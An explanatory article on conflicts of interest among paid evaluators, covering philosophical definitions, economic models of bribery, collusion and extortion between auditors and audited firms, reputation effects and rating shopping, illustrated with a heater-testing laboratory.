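# Evaluators paid by an interested party: hidden incentives and what they do to measurement

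## What makes an evaluator's interest a conflict of interest

An evaluator is a person, a firm or an AI system that measures someone's work and reports the result so that other people can rely on it. Accountants audit companies for investors, laboratories test products for buyers, and medical researchers run trials of drugs that doctors will prescribe. In many of these fields, the party being evaluated, or someone else who gains from a good result, pays the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to prefer one result over another. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to define when such a reason becomes a conflict of interest, and economists have studied how it affects the report.

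### Three roles

Suppose a manufacturer of electric heaters pays a laboratory to certify that its heaters do not overheat, and prints the certificate on the box. The laboratory is the evaluator. The manufacturer is an interested party, meaning anyone who gains or loses depending on what the laboratory reports. A rival firm that hopes for a failed test is also an interested party. The buyers are the relying party, because they act on the report and need it to be accurate.

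Economists would describe the buyers' difficulty as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). Buyers leave the testing to a laboratory because they cannot do it at home. Only the laboratory knows how many heaters it tested, for how long, and what happened to any that smoked. Its interests also differ from the buyers', who want the truth about the heater, while the laboratory wants income and would prefer not to repeat the test. The problem arises only when all of these conditions hold. Buyers would not have to trust the laboratory if they could easily repeat the test themselves, and its private information would do no harm if it wanted exactly what they want.

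In the textbook principal-agent problem, the principal pays the agent and can write a contract that rewards good work. The heater buyers can't do this, because the laboratory's contract is with the manufacturer. Dilworth (1994), in *The Ethical Importance of Conflicts of Interest*, discusses Robert Baum's point about the same arrangement in accountancy. On this view, auditors have a conflict built into the job, because the American accountants' code of ethics grew out of a tradition in which a professional's first duty is to the paying client, yet it also obliges accountants to serve the public, who don't pay them.

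The manufacturer wants its own certificate to be favourable, but it also wants certificates in general to be credible. Davis and Johnston, in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, observe that a company benefits from its audit because the public can trust the resulting figures. Similarly, a heater certificate that nobody believed would be worthless to the firm that paid for it. This need for credibility puts some limit on how hard the manufacturer can push for a favourable result.

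### Two accounts of conflict of interest

The term "conflict of interest" is fairly new. Davis and Johnston date its first use by an American court, in roughly its present sense, to 1949, and know of no ordinary English dictionary with an entry for it before 1971. Usage still varies between professions, and two philosophical accounts have shaped most of the discussion.

Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, writes in *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"* that someone has a conflict of interest when she is supposed to exercise judgement on another's behalf and has a special interest that makes her less likely to judge correctly. Connections and commitments count as such interests, as well as money.

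Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, defined a conflict of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as "a set of conditions in which professional judgment concerning a primary interest" tends to come under the undue influence of a secondary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes the full definition, which gives a patient's welfare and the validity of research as examples of primary interests and financial gain as an example of a secondary one. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), Thompson calls most secondary interests legitimate within limits and objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. His later definition is also stricter,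 because it requires a reasonable belief, based on experience of similar cases, that the circumstances create a substantial risk of undue influence.

Under both accounts, the heater laboratory has a conflict of interest if it hopes for more orders. The accounts differ when two duties conflict. Lawyers call it a conflict of interest when one lawyer represents both plaintiff and defendant in a case. Davis's account can accommodate this usage, since loyalty to one client makes the lawyer's judgment on behalf of the other less reliable. In Thompson's scheme, neither duty is a secondary interest. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on his work in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, and therefore classified such cases separately, as conflicts of obligation. A laboratory has a conflict of obligation if it has promised the manufacturer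 confidentiality and also owes buyers a warning.

Davis's and Thompson's accounts also differ in a way that matters more for paid evaluators. Davis's definition requires the evaluator to be judging on someone's behalf, so a laboratory might object that it works for the manufacturer and owes buyers nothing. A critic would then have to show that the laboratory took on a duty to the public by issuing a public certificate. On Thompson's account the objection does not help, because the purpose of testing is an accurate result, whoever ordered the test.

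Davis and Thompson also disagree about whether a conflict of interest can be merely apparent. Davis says it can, if the person can show that she lacks the interest or that there is no reason why it should affect her. Thompson rejects the distinction between actual and apparent conflicts because outsiders cannot see an evaluator's motives. In his view, every conflict depends on how the situation looks to reasonable people who know the publicly available facts.

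Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, still finds a clear definition elusive, and proposes one that starts from Davis but covers threats to good judgement in the broadest terms. For evaluators, the two older accounts combine fairly easily into one definition: a conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest tends to interfere with a judgement the evaluator owes to someone else, whether or not it does interfere.

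That definition applies whether or not the relying party knows about the interest. An incentive, meaning a reason to report one result rather than another, is hidden if the relying party does not know about it. Buyers who do not know that the manufacturer pays the laboratory will take its certificate at face value. Knowing would let them look for a second opinion or discount the certificate, though they might not discount it by the right amount.

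### Bias, error, bribery and advocacy

Bias is a tendency for results to err in one direction, whereas a conflict of interest is part of the evaluator's situation. Either can occur without the other. A laboratory with a badly calibrated thermometer will pass dangerous heaters even if it has no incentive to, and a laboratory under heavy commercial pressure may still report every reading correctly.

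Some critics argue that we should stop worrying about conflicts of interest. The National Academies' *Introduction* to the same Institute of Medicine report gives their reasons, which are that a financial tie does not prove that anyone's judgement went wrong, that few people misbehave, and that it would be better to look for bias directly. Thompson replies that the people affected by a decision can seldom assess it on its merits, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. His reply applies especially to evaluators, because buyers who could tell a sound certificate from an unsound one would not need the laboratory. The critics' argument is stronger where an outsider can easily repeat the measurement.

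Honest error is different from a conflict of interest. Davis, in *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, distinguishes an engineer who fails in competence, because she does not know what members of her profession expect each other to know, from one who fails in independence, because some pressure or loyalty makes her less likely to do what a competent engineer would do. He warns that conflicts do not always produce mistakes in the payer's favour. Someone with a stake may favour her own side without knowing it, which psychologists call motivated judgement, or may try so hard to be fair that she is too harsh on it. She cannot tell which she is doing. Someone who relies on the result and knows of the conflict therefore cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

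Bribery is payment for a particular result. It usually rests on a side contract, an agreement between the evaluator and the interested party that the relying party does not see. Carson's *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004) quotes Davis's view that a bribe as such creates something more serious than a conflict of interest, at least disloyalty and at worst a crime. The offer of a bribe, however, can create a conflict, as it does for the laboratory manager while she is deciding whether to accept. Once she takes the bribe and signs a false certificate, she has betrayed the buyers, which is worse than having a conflict of interest.

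An advocate also favours the party who pays, but does so openly. Davis and Johnston contrast the trial lawyer, who serves her client's interest and leaves the other side or the judge to find the weaknesses in her case, with the auditor, who must look for bad news and may not withhold it. One profession can include both roles. Dilworth notes that an accountant may resolve doubtful tax questions in her client's favour if she has reasonable support for doing so. Advocacy does little harm when the audience recognises it and someone else argues the other side. It becomes a problem when it is presented to the relying party as an evaluation.

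### The forms payment takes

Payment here means anything of value to the evaluator. Its influence depends less on its size than on the difference between what the evaluator can expect after a favourable report and after an unfavourable one. A large fee paid regardless of the report's conclusions creates no such difference.

| Form of payment | Why a favourable report is worth more | Trace it leaves |
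|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | It is not, if the parties never deal again | Contract and invoice |
| Contingent fee | The fee falls due only on the result the client wants | Contract, unless the terms are oral |
| Repeat business | A satisfied client returns | Later orders, which have innocent explanations |
| Other services to the same client | A displeased client can take that work elsewhere | Accounts, often those of another department |
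| Equity | The evaluator's holding rises in value | Share register, unless a relative or a fund holds the shares |
| Access to products, data or people | The client can shut out a critic | Often none |
| A future job | The client hires people it likes | None before the appointment |

Contingent fees create the crudest form of conflict of interest, and the accounting profession bans them for audits. Flat fees can create one too, although Dilworth thinks virtually nobody would object to a flat fee. In a passage that Carson quotes, the philosopher Michael Bayles points out that a professional on a flat fee earns the same however little she does, and so has an interest in doing little. In a heater laboratory, that interest favors passing results, since a laboratory that looks less hard will find fewer faults.

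A flat fee also usually comes with the prospect of more work. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory charges 10,000 dollars per test and is testing a heater whose manufacturer has five more models to certify. The laboratory thinks it has a 90% chance of getting all five if the heater passes and a 40% chance if it fails. Its expected future fees are then 45,000 dollars after a pass and 20,000 after a failure. The difference of 25,000 dollars, which does not appear in the contract, is two and a half times the fee for the current test.

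An auditor's conflict of interest grows when it also sells other services to the company it audits. Davis and Johnston describe how large accounting firms, as audit prices fell, came to earn far more from consulting for their audit clients than from the audits. One observer they cite put the income of Arthur Andersen's Houston office from the energy company Enron at a million dollars a week while it was auditing the company. An audit firm that sells a client its own financial control software must be ready to report the software's faults to the public, even if this upsets the client. Dilworth, writing before Enron collapsed, underestimated this conflict in arguing that there might be little or none because the software embodied the firm's best judgement about how to keep accounts. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling many such services to the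 companies they audit.

A financial stake helps the people who rely on an evaluator if it pays her for being right, but harms them if it pays her for a particular answer. An auditor who owns shares in the company she audits may suppress signs of trouble to protect the value of her shares. But investors like to see fund managers put their own money into the funds they run, because those managers lose money when the fund does badly.

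The incentives in the last rows of the table, and the hope of repeat business, are the easiest to hide because nothing has changed hands at the time of the report. A contingent fee requires an agreement and shares require an owner, but an expectation of access or a job may exist only in the evaluator's head, and the interested party may never have mentioned it. Small favours are also easy to overlook. Davis discusses a state licensing board whose members would accept travel, lodging and meals worth perhaps 500 dollars each from an engineering society. He treats this as a real but minor conflict, arguing that a gift carries more emotional weight than the cash that paid for it.

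### Hard and soft information

How much an incentive can affect a report depends on what the report contains. Economists call information hard if its holder can withhold it but not forge it, and soft if the reader has only the holder's word for it. The readings from a sealed temperature logger that anyone can read out afterwards are hard information, so an interested party can pay to have them withheld but not to have them changed. It can pay an evaluator to change soft information, such as the opinion that a heater is well made.

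Whether information is hard or soft depends partly on the reader. A spreadsheet of heater temperatures is hard information for a regulator who can seize the heaters and retest them, but nearly soft for a shopper. Most reports mix the two, because someone has to decide which heaters to test and at what room temperature before testing begins. Thompson counts the professional's discretion among the factors that make a conflict severe, along with the value of the secondary interest and the length and closeness of the relationship. He argues that the more closely a study follows conventional methods, the less room it leaves for improper influence. A fixed protocol moves some of the evaluator's choices out of the soft category, but only if someone can check that the laboratory followed it.

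### Four test cases

A laboratory that has depended on a manufacturer's orders for twenty years has a conflict of interest, even if it has never shaded a result. Thompson is explicit that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone, and that saying so is not an accusation. Davis would not count this as a conflict if the laboratory could show that there is no reason why the money should affect it. A clean record doesn't quite show that, because the laboratory is still under pressure to please the manufacturer. A single flat fee, paid in advance by a client the laboratory will never deal with again, would come much closer to showing it.

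An evaluator who takes no money can also have a conflict of interest. Suppose she reviews heaters for a consumer website and hopes that the manufacturer will lend her next year's model before it reaches the shops. She has a conflict, and her incentive is hidden unless she tells her readers about it. If a form asked only about payments, she could truthfully leave it blank. The National Academies list professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends among secondary interests, and explain that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to quantify and regulate, not because it corrupts more. The definition does not cover everything an evaluator might hope for, because Thompson requires a substantial risk, supported by experience of similar cases. A reviewer's general wish for a successful career would not count, but her dependence on one manufacturer for early samples could.

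Having the buyer pay for the test sometimes removes the conflict of interest, but the buyer may also want a particular result. Suppose a hotel chain commissions a test of heaters after its purchasing manager has already ordered four thousand of them, so he wants them to pass. The chain is now both relying party and interested party, and a laboratory that wants its next contract has reason to please the manager against the interests of the guests and the chain itself. The chain knows it is paying the laboratory, but its directors may not know what result the manager wanted. Another buyer might want the heaters to fail so it can get its money back, which would give the laboratory the same kind of conflict but a reason to fail them instead.

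Lastly, a broker sends the laboratory unmarked heaters and pays for the tests, so the laboratory does not know who the client is. Carson ties conflict of interest to a person's difficulty in carrying out her duties. He finds no genuine conflict when an official's decision affects a cousin she cares nothing about, because nothing tempts her. A laboratory that cannot identify its client is in a similar position with regard to that client. However, Carson's fuller definition, published in 1994, also includes conflicts that the person only believes exist, so a laboratory that wrongly guesses that the heaters come from its best customer has a conflict of interest. A laboratory can also know that passing heaters is good for business without knowing who the client is, if brokers send more work to laboratories that pass more heaters.

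## How an interested party can buy a report

An interested party can pay the evaluator for the report it wants. Economists have modelled such deals since the 1980s to learn whether an evaluator who might take a bribe is still worth hiring, and how much it costs to make her refuse.

### Tirole's model

Most of this work builds on Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published in a journal the following year. It studies what happens when a monitor and the party being monitored make a deal of their own. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, names an earlier paper, Antle's *The Auditor as an Economic Agent* (1982), as one of the first models in which one party hires a second to monitor a third.

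Tirole's three parties are an agent who does the work, a supervisor who finds out something about it, and a principal who relies on the supervisor's report. In one of his examples they are a worker, a manager and shareholders, and in another they are a PhD student, a PhD adviser and the economics profession. With the heaters, the agent is the manufacturer, the supervisor is the laboratory and the principal is the buyers.

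Tirole explains the model with a factory. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and only he knows how hard he tries to avoid faults. A production engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample. The employer sees only that the pieces have arrived. She sets both men's pay in advance, and can make it depend on what the engineer reports. If the two men cannot make deals with each other, she can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, so that he has no reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports many faults.

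The fixed wage stops working once the engineer and the worker can agree on a side contract that the employer doesn't see. The engineer loses nothing by reporting fewer faults than he found, so even a small bribe will persuade him. Tirole shows that if the employer can observe only delivery, and the engineer can always understate the faults, then the engineer is useless to her no matter how much she pays him. Without side contracts, she could have had all his information for his wage. Tirole expects that the bribe usually won't be money.

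The employer's position improves if the engineer's findings are hard information, which he can hide but not forge. She can then reward him for producing the faulty pieces. To find the best reward, economists consider only contracts that leave the supervisor and the agent nothing to gain from a side contract. An example shows why this restriction doesn't exclude a better contract. Suppose the employer pays the worker 100 for a clean sample and pays the engineer nothing extra for finding faults. The engineer finds some, and the worker gives him 60 to keep quiet, but only 48 reaches him because the payment is awkward to hide. The employer has spent 100 on a false report, and the worker has kept 40. She could instead have promised 48 to the engineer and 40 to the worker whenever the engineer produces faulty pieces. Both men would be as well off, they could not gain from a new bribe, and the employer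 would spend 88 and learn the truth. She can replace any side contract she foresees in the same way.

The argument assumes that the employer foresees the possibility of bribery and that all evaluators are alike. A reward large enough to keep a corruptible evaluator honest is wasted on one who would never take a bribe, so an employer who can't tell them apart may find it cheaper to tolerate some bribery. Where the argument does hold, nobody pays a bribe, but the possibility of bribery still costs the employer money because she has to pay the evaluator enough to refuse.

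### What an honest failing report costs

Suppose the laboratory has found a heater that overheats and holds a sealed temperature log that proves it. The buyers can't write the laboratory's contract, so we assume a regulator writes it for them. Acemoglu makes a similar simplification in *Monitoring and Collusion* (1994). Managers usually hire the auditor in practice, but he assumes the shareholders set her pay, on the grounds that they could refuse to back a manager who rejected an auditor hired on terms that rule out collusion.

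A pass is worth G to the manufacturer, so G is the most it will pay to make the log disappear. The laboratory receives only a share k of whatever the manufacturer spends, because they have to disguise the payment, or because it takes the form of favours that are worth less to the laboratory than they cost. If the laboratory documents the failure instead, the regulator pays it a bonus w. If it hides the failure, there is a probability p that a back-check, which is a second and independent test of the same heater, will expose it, and it will then have to pay a penalty F. Hiding the failure brings in at most kG and costs pF on average, while reporting it brings in w. The laboratory therefore reports honestly if

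w + pF ≥ kG.

If, for example, G = 100 and k = 0.8, the bonus must be at least 80 without back-checks. If the regulator back-checks one heater in ten and the penalty is 500, the laboratory expects to lose 50 by hiding the failure, so a bonus of 30 is enough. The table shows how the answer changes with the circumstances.

| Back-checks and penalty | Other circumstances | Smallest sufficient bonus |
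|---|---|---|
| None | 80% of a bribe reaches the laboratory | 80 |
| 10% of heaters, penalty 500 | 80% of a bribe reaches the laboratory | 30 |
| 10% of heaters, penalty 500 | As above, but the laboratory has only 200 to lose | 60 |
| 10% of heaters, penalty 500 | Only 50% of a bribe reaches the laboratory | 0 |
| 16% of heaters, penalty 500 | 80% of a bribe reaches the laboratory | 0 |

These figures are slightly too high if a back-check also makes the manufacturer lose its certificate. A pass bought with a bribe would then be worth only 90 to the manufacturer, and the bonus could fall from 30 to 22. The figures are too low if the regulator seldom carries out the back-checks it threatens. In an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, researchers did carry out the back-checks.

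A bonus of this kind can use up most of what the evaluator's information is worth. In Baliga's version of a model that Tirole published in 1992, the supervisor looks for evidence of what the work costs the agent. Suppose, again for illustration, that a hotel chain wants a custom-made heater that is worth 200 to it. Half of all suppliers can make one for 60, and the other half for 100. Half the suppliers would refuse an offer of 60, so the chain does better to offer everyone 100. It then hires a cost auditor, who finds proof of low costs in half of the orders that go to low-cost suppliers, or a quarter of all orders.

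With that proof, the chain needs to pay the supplier only 60. But the supplier would give up to 40 to suppress it, of which 32 would reach the auditor, so the chain has to pay the auditor 32 for producing it. The chain therefore saves 8 on a quarter of its orders, or an average of 2 per order, before it pays the auditor's ordinary fee. An auditor who couldn't be bribed would save it an average of 10. In general, the average saving is the chance of finding proof, times the difference in costs, times 1 − k. If bribes reached the auditor in full, the chain would save nothing and have no reason to hire him.

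Kessler (2000), in *On monitoring and collusion in hierarchies*, is much more optimistic. In her model, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra as long as the supervisor can conceal evidence but not forge it, whatever kind of penalty the principal can impose on the agent. Her result probably differs because her supervisor monitors something the agent chooses. A supplier does not choose its costs, so the auditor will sometimes find that they are low and the chain will have to pay the bonus. Kessler's supervisor monitors effort, which the agent does choose. If heaters overheat only when the manufacturer is careless, and the manufacturer knows that the laboratory earns more by reporting carelessness than by hiding it, the manufacturer will take care and the regulator will never have to pay the bonus. Kessler concludes that a principal does better to monitor what agents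 do than to test their ability or technology. However, most real tests pick up bad luck as well as carelessness, so a regulator should expect to pay the bonus sometimes.

### When there is only the evaluator's word

The bonus works because the laboratory cannot forge the temperature log. If the laboratory reported an opinion instead, such as that the heater is badly made, it could earn 80 by failing any heater, even a sound one, and nobody could show that it was lying. Baliga raises the same problem with Tirole's contract.

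The laboratory can also extort the manufacturer by threatening to fail a good heater unless the manufacturer pays. Only 80% of what the manufacturer spends reaches the laboratory, so to match the bonus of 80 for failing the heater, it would have to spend 100, which is all that the pass is worth. The bonus that made it pointless to bribe the laboratory over a bad heater therefore also lets the laboratory take everything the maker of a good heater would gain from a pass.

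Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, explain how bribery and extortion weaken the agent's incentive to do good work. A careless manufacturer can bribe the laboratory for a pass, and the laboratory can extort money from a careful one by threatening to fail it. Suppose a pass is worth 100, a careless manufacturer can buy one for 80, and a careful one has to pay 50 to avoid a false failure. The careful manufacturer nets 50 and the careless one 20, so taking care is worth only 30, compared with 100 if the laboratory were honest.

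If the bonus is abolished, a laboratory no longer profits from inventing failures, but it can still threaten to invent them, and bribing it becomes cheap again. A laboratory on a fixed fee loses nothing by failing a sound heater. Angelucci and Russo assume that a supervisor with nothing to lose may well harm the agent, for instance to punish a refusal to deal. They also summarise a model by Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2010), in which the supervisor and the agent can manipulate the evidence together but not separately. Even in that model, the principal cannot make full use of the supervisor's information, because measures against collusion interfere with measures against extortion.

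Baliga nevertheless finds a contract under which soft information costs the principal no more than hard information. It relies on the agent knowing what the supervisor has found. In the hotel example, the chain simultaneously asks the auditor and the supplier whether the auditor has found that costs are low. If both say yes, the chain pays the supplier 60 and the auditor 32. If both say no, it pays the supplier 100 and the auditor nothing. If their answers differ, it pays neither.

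An auditor who invents a finding gains nothing, because the supplier will contradict him. The two can't profit by lying together either. If the auditor has found low costs, denying it together earns the supplier an extra 40, but even if the supplier pays him all of it, he receives only 32, which he could have had for telling the truth. If he has found nothing, claiming together that costs are low earns them 92 in total, compared with 100 for telling the truth.

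The scheme is ingenious, but it needs a principal who can withhold payment from both sides, which people buying heaters in a shop can't do. It is also vulnerable to extortion, which Baliga does not consider, as Angelucci and Russo point out. An auditor who has found nothing earns nothing whether or not he agrees with the supplier, so he can threaten, at no cost to himself, to contradict a low-cost supplier and deprive it of its profit of 40. Chiou's *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* studies how far Baliga's result depends on the details of the model, and finds that collusion may become a worse problem when the supervisor is thinking about her career. The principal then has reason not to tell her next employer everything about her performance.

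Angelucci and Russo's own solution is to let the supervisor make deals with the agent before he does the work. In their model, a supervisor who can make deals only afterwards is useless, because the two of them will send whichever reports pay best. If she can make deals with him beforehand, she can promise not to extort money from him later. The principal rewards both of them when the work turns out well, so it is in the supervisor's interest to make that promise and get the agent to work hard. For the heaters, this would mean hiring the laboratory while the manufacturer is still designing them, and paying it more if few catch fire over the following years. This works only if the supervisor can be trusted to keep her promise and everyone eventually sees the result.

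The principal can also give each side a reason to inform on the other. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing*, a CESifo working paper, uses the same three-tier structure to show how whistle-blowing can guard against both kinds of deal.

### Paying the evaluator not to look

So far the manufacturer has paid the laboratory to hide a test result. It could also pay in advance for a test that finds nothing. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model. They call it ex ante collusion, because the supervisor agrees to stop monitoring before there is anything to misreport. This arrangement is harder to prove than suppressing a result. A laboratory that has barely tested the heater can truthfully say that it found no fault, and if a back-check finds one, the laboratory can blame bad luck.

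Suppose one heater in five is faulty, neither side yet knows which, and a proper test costs the laboratory 5. There are no back-checks, and the bonus for a documented failure is 80, just enough to stop the laboratory hiding one. If the laboratory tests the heater, it can expect a bonus of 16, or 11 after paying for the test. The manufacturer has a 20% chance of losing 100, so it will pay up to 20 to avoid the test, of which 16 reaches the laboratory. The laboratory can therefore get up to 16 by not testing, compared with 11 by testing.

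The regulator has to raise the bonus to 105 to make the test worthwhile. The extra 25 is the cost of the test divided by the chance that it finds a fault. If a test cost 1 and half of all heaters were faulty, the extra would be only 2. In Bac and Kucuksenel's fuller model, the principal can ignore ex ante collusion when monitoring is cheap and likely to find evidence. Otherwise she has to widen the gap between what she pays for an empty report and for one that contains evidence.

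Tests for rare faults are therefore the easiest to corrupt in this way. If one heater in a hundred were faulty and the test still cost 5, the bonus would have to be 580. A regulator would do better to spend its money checking that the laboratory had run the test.

### Deals that no court will enforce

All these calculations assume that the parties keep their side contracts, but a laboratory can't sue a manufacturer for an unpaid bribe. The manufacturer can refuse to pay after the heater passes, or the laboratory can take the money and fail the heater anyway. Angelucci and Russo quote the economist Hideshi Itoh, who grants that it is extreme to assume that people keep such promises but adds that "it also appears extreme to assume that no promise can be honored".

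People who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to keep their word. Suppose a manufacturer submits one faulty heater a year, gains 100 each time one passes, and promises the laboratory 80 for each pass, leaving itself 20 a year. If it refused to pay this year's bribe, it would save 80 once, but the laboratory would report every fault from then on. If the manufacturer values each year's income at 0.9 times the income of the year before, the 20 a year it would lose from next year onwards is worth 180 today, so it pays. A manufacturer that expected only one faulty heater every four years would lose about 45 by cheating the laboratory, which is less than the 80 it would save, so the laboratory could not trust it to pay.

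Tirole concludes that long relationships have a drawback, because they help supervisors and agents enforce their side deals. He suggests this is one reason why organisations use outside consultants and governments move civil servants around. Acemoglu notes that this explanation fits badly with the usual assumption that people can rely on every side deal. If they could, strangers would collude as easily as old acquaintances, and moving civil servants around would achieve nothing.

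The simplest fix is to include the risk of a broken promise among the reasons k is less than 1. A laboratory that thinks the manufacturer has only a 50% chance of paying should value the promise at half its face value. The laboratory then needs a smaller bonus to stay honest with a new client than with one it has known for years. But a long relationship also creates an incentive that doesn't depend on a promise.

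### Losing the client

Suppose that a manufacturer is worth 10 a year to the laboratory as a client, starting next year, and will leave if its heater fails. With the same discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, or 90 in total. An honest failing report would cost the laboratory this 90, which is more than the 80 it could receive from the largest possible bribe in the earlier example. The manufacturer doesn't have to offer a bribe, so nothing is lost in disguising one. Even with back-checks on one heater in ten and a penalty of 500, the laboratory would be 40 better off on average if it hid the failure.

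The 10 a year has to be income that the laboratory could not earn elsewhere. If another client would replace the first on equally good terms, losing the first costs the laboratory nothing. For this reason, Acemoglu finds that collusion is more likely in a less competitive audit market, where auditors earn more from each client than they need to stay in business. He quotes Schandl (1978), a writer on auditing, who thought it hypocritical that the rules disqualify an auditor whose wife owns a share in the client but ignore the much larger problem of an auditor who is afraid to lose the client.

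Fear of dismissal can influence an evaluator only if the threat is believable. Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* shows that a monitor and an agent can collude without a side contract if the monitor expects to profit from the relationship in future and the agent has the authority to end it and can credibly threaten to do so. The threat is credible only if dismissing the monitor would not alarm the principal too much. For example, shareholders may become suspicious if a company fires its auditor just after a bad report.

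A manager's threat to dismiss an auditor is stronger when companies also change auditors for innocent reasons. Acemoglu argues that giving auditors extra tasks makes collusion easier because the company can then blame a dismissal on the other work. This objection to selling consulting services to audit clients is separate from concerns about the money those services bring in. A dismissal looks suspicious if most auditors speak up, but if most keep quiet, most dismissals will have innocent causes and shareholders will think little of them, so a manager can safely threaten the next auditor. The same market could therefore end up with most auditors speaking up or most keeping quiet.

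This changes which remedy works best. Acemoglu observes that in practice the threat of lawsuits does more than bonuses to control auditors, and his model without side contracts suggests why this may be sensible. Bonuses make the auditor's position more lucrative, so she has more to lose if the client dismisses her, whereas penalties make it less lucrative. He finds that a flat fee combined with the threat of punishment can control the auditor better than rewards do.

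The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo examined the auditor's dependence on her clients in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). An auditor who knows a client's books can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer, and changing auditors is expensive for the client. The auditor therefore earns extra income from each existing client, which she would lose if the client left. But she earns similar income from her other clients, and may lose that too if they learn that she has covered something up. DeAngelo argued that this income works like a bond that the auditor forfeits if she cheats. A large firm has more of this income to lose, so it has less reason to give in to any one client.

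In a simple example, every client is worth 90, and a cover-up has a 10% chance of coming to light and driving all the other clients away. A laboratory with five other clients gains 90 by hiding a failure and expects to lose 45, so it hides the failure. With twenty other clients, it would expect to lose 180, so it reports the failure. The gain and the expected loss are equal at ten other clients.

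That conclusion depends heavily on the other clients leaving. Manufacturers with sound heaters would have reason to leave, because a discredited laboratory's certificate would no longer help them sell. Manufacturers with doubtful heaters might stay as long as shops still accepted the certificate. If a scandal drove away only one client in ten, the laboratory would need a hundred other clients before honesty became more profitable. How much reputation protects the public is therefore largely an empirical question.

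DeAngelo's argument also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. A partner whose bonus and promotion depend on one large client bears most of the loss if that client leaves, while her colleagues share the damage if the firm's reputation suffers. Enron mattered far more to Arthur Andersen's Houston office than to the firm as a whole. Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and had about as much to lose as any auditor could. It lost its other clients after Enron collapsed, but that risk had not made the Houston auditors stand up to Enron.

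## How true measurements can still mislead

An interested party can get a misleading result from honest evaluators. If a heater manufacturer decides which tests to run or which certificates buyers see, buyers can overrate the heater even when every laboratory reports exactly what it measured. Economists have studied several ways of doing this, and some work even on buyers who know exactly what the manufacturer is doing.

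### The best of five honest tests

Suppose a heater's true safety score is 50. Laboratory tests are unbiased but imprecise, so their scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The manufacturer orders five independent tests and prints only the highest score on the box. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the score on the box will average about 61.6, even though no laboratory has done anything wrong.

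If shops stock only heaters that score at least 60, this heater has a 16% chance of being stocked with one test and a 58% chance with five. Each extra test adds less than the one before, with the second raising the expected best score by 5.6 points and the fifth by only 1.3, so the number of tests a manufacturer orders will depend on what they cost. The same arithmetic applies to a company that privately tests several versions of an AI model and publishes the best result.

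Evaluator shopping means obtaining several evaluations, or approaching several evaluators, and using the most favourable. Most of the theory concerns credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a bond or similar investment is to default. The issuer, who sells the investment, usually pays for the rating. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, who acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that the market doesn't know which agencies saw a deal without being hired to rate it.

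Shopping for the best evaluation helps a seller only if honest evaluators disagree. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings had become inflated only recently, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They assume that each agency's forecast is unbiased, and argue that shopping began to matter when assets became more complex, because forecasts differ more when assets are harder to value. In the heater example, the best of five scores would be 52.3 for a simple product whose tests have a standard deviation of 2, and 73.3 for an equally good but complicated one with a standard deviation of 20, even if every tester is honest.

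### Trusting investors and a second opinion

A best-of-five score would mislead no one if every buyer knew about the other four tests. Bolton and colleagues therefore distinguish sophisticated investors, who understand the incentives of issuers and agencies, from trusting investors, who take ratings at face value. Trusting investors aren't necessarily foolish, since they may be pension fund managers whose pay depends little on how the investment turns out, or who are allowed to buy only highly rated assets.

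In the model, an agency posts a fee, studies the investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so it never buys a bad one. The agency may inflate a rating to earn the fee, but it loses future business if investors find out. When that risk is large enough, the agency rates truthfully.

An issuer can mislead investors even when the rating agencies are truthful. Suppose half of all investments are good and each of two truthful agencies judges correctly 80% of the time. In 32% of cases, one agency calls the investment good and the other calls it bad. The two ratings cancel out, leaving a 50% chance that the investment is good. The issuer publishes only the favourable rating, and trusting investors conclude the chance is 80%. Sophisticated investors notice that the second rating is missing and guess that it was unfavourable.

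With a single truthful agency, a published good rating does mean an 80% chance. The issuer can still suppress a bad rating, but then it has no rating to show. Bolton and colleagues find that two truthful agencies can therefore serve the market worse than one, even though they collect more information. An issuer with one good rating often earns the most by setting a price so high that only trusting investors will pay it, so they buy too much and sophisticated investors buy nothing.

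That result holds only if enough investors are trusting. If all investors were sophisticated, no issuer would shop for ratings. It also assumes the agencies are equally truthful in both cases, since two truthful agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings. Even so, it undermines the common assumption that a second opinion must help. A second opinion helps if the reader sees it, and in the model, requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies would work better than unregulated competition.

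### Choosing the test

The manufacturer can still gain by choosing the right test even if it may order only one, buyers know exactly how the test works, and the result is always made public. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains this with a prosecutor who decides which investigation to run and must report everything it finds. The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

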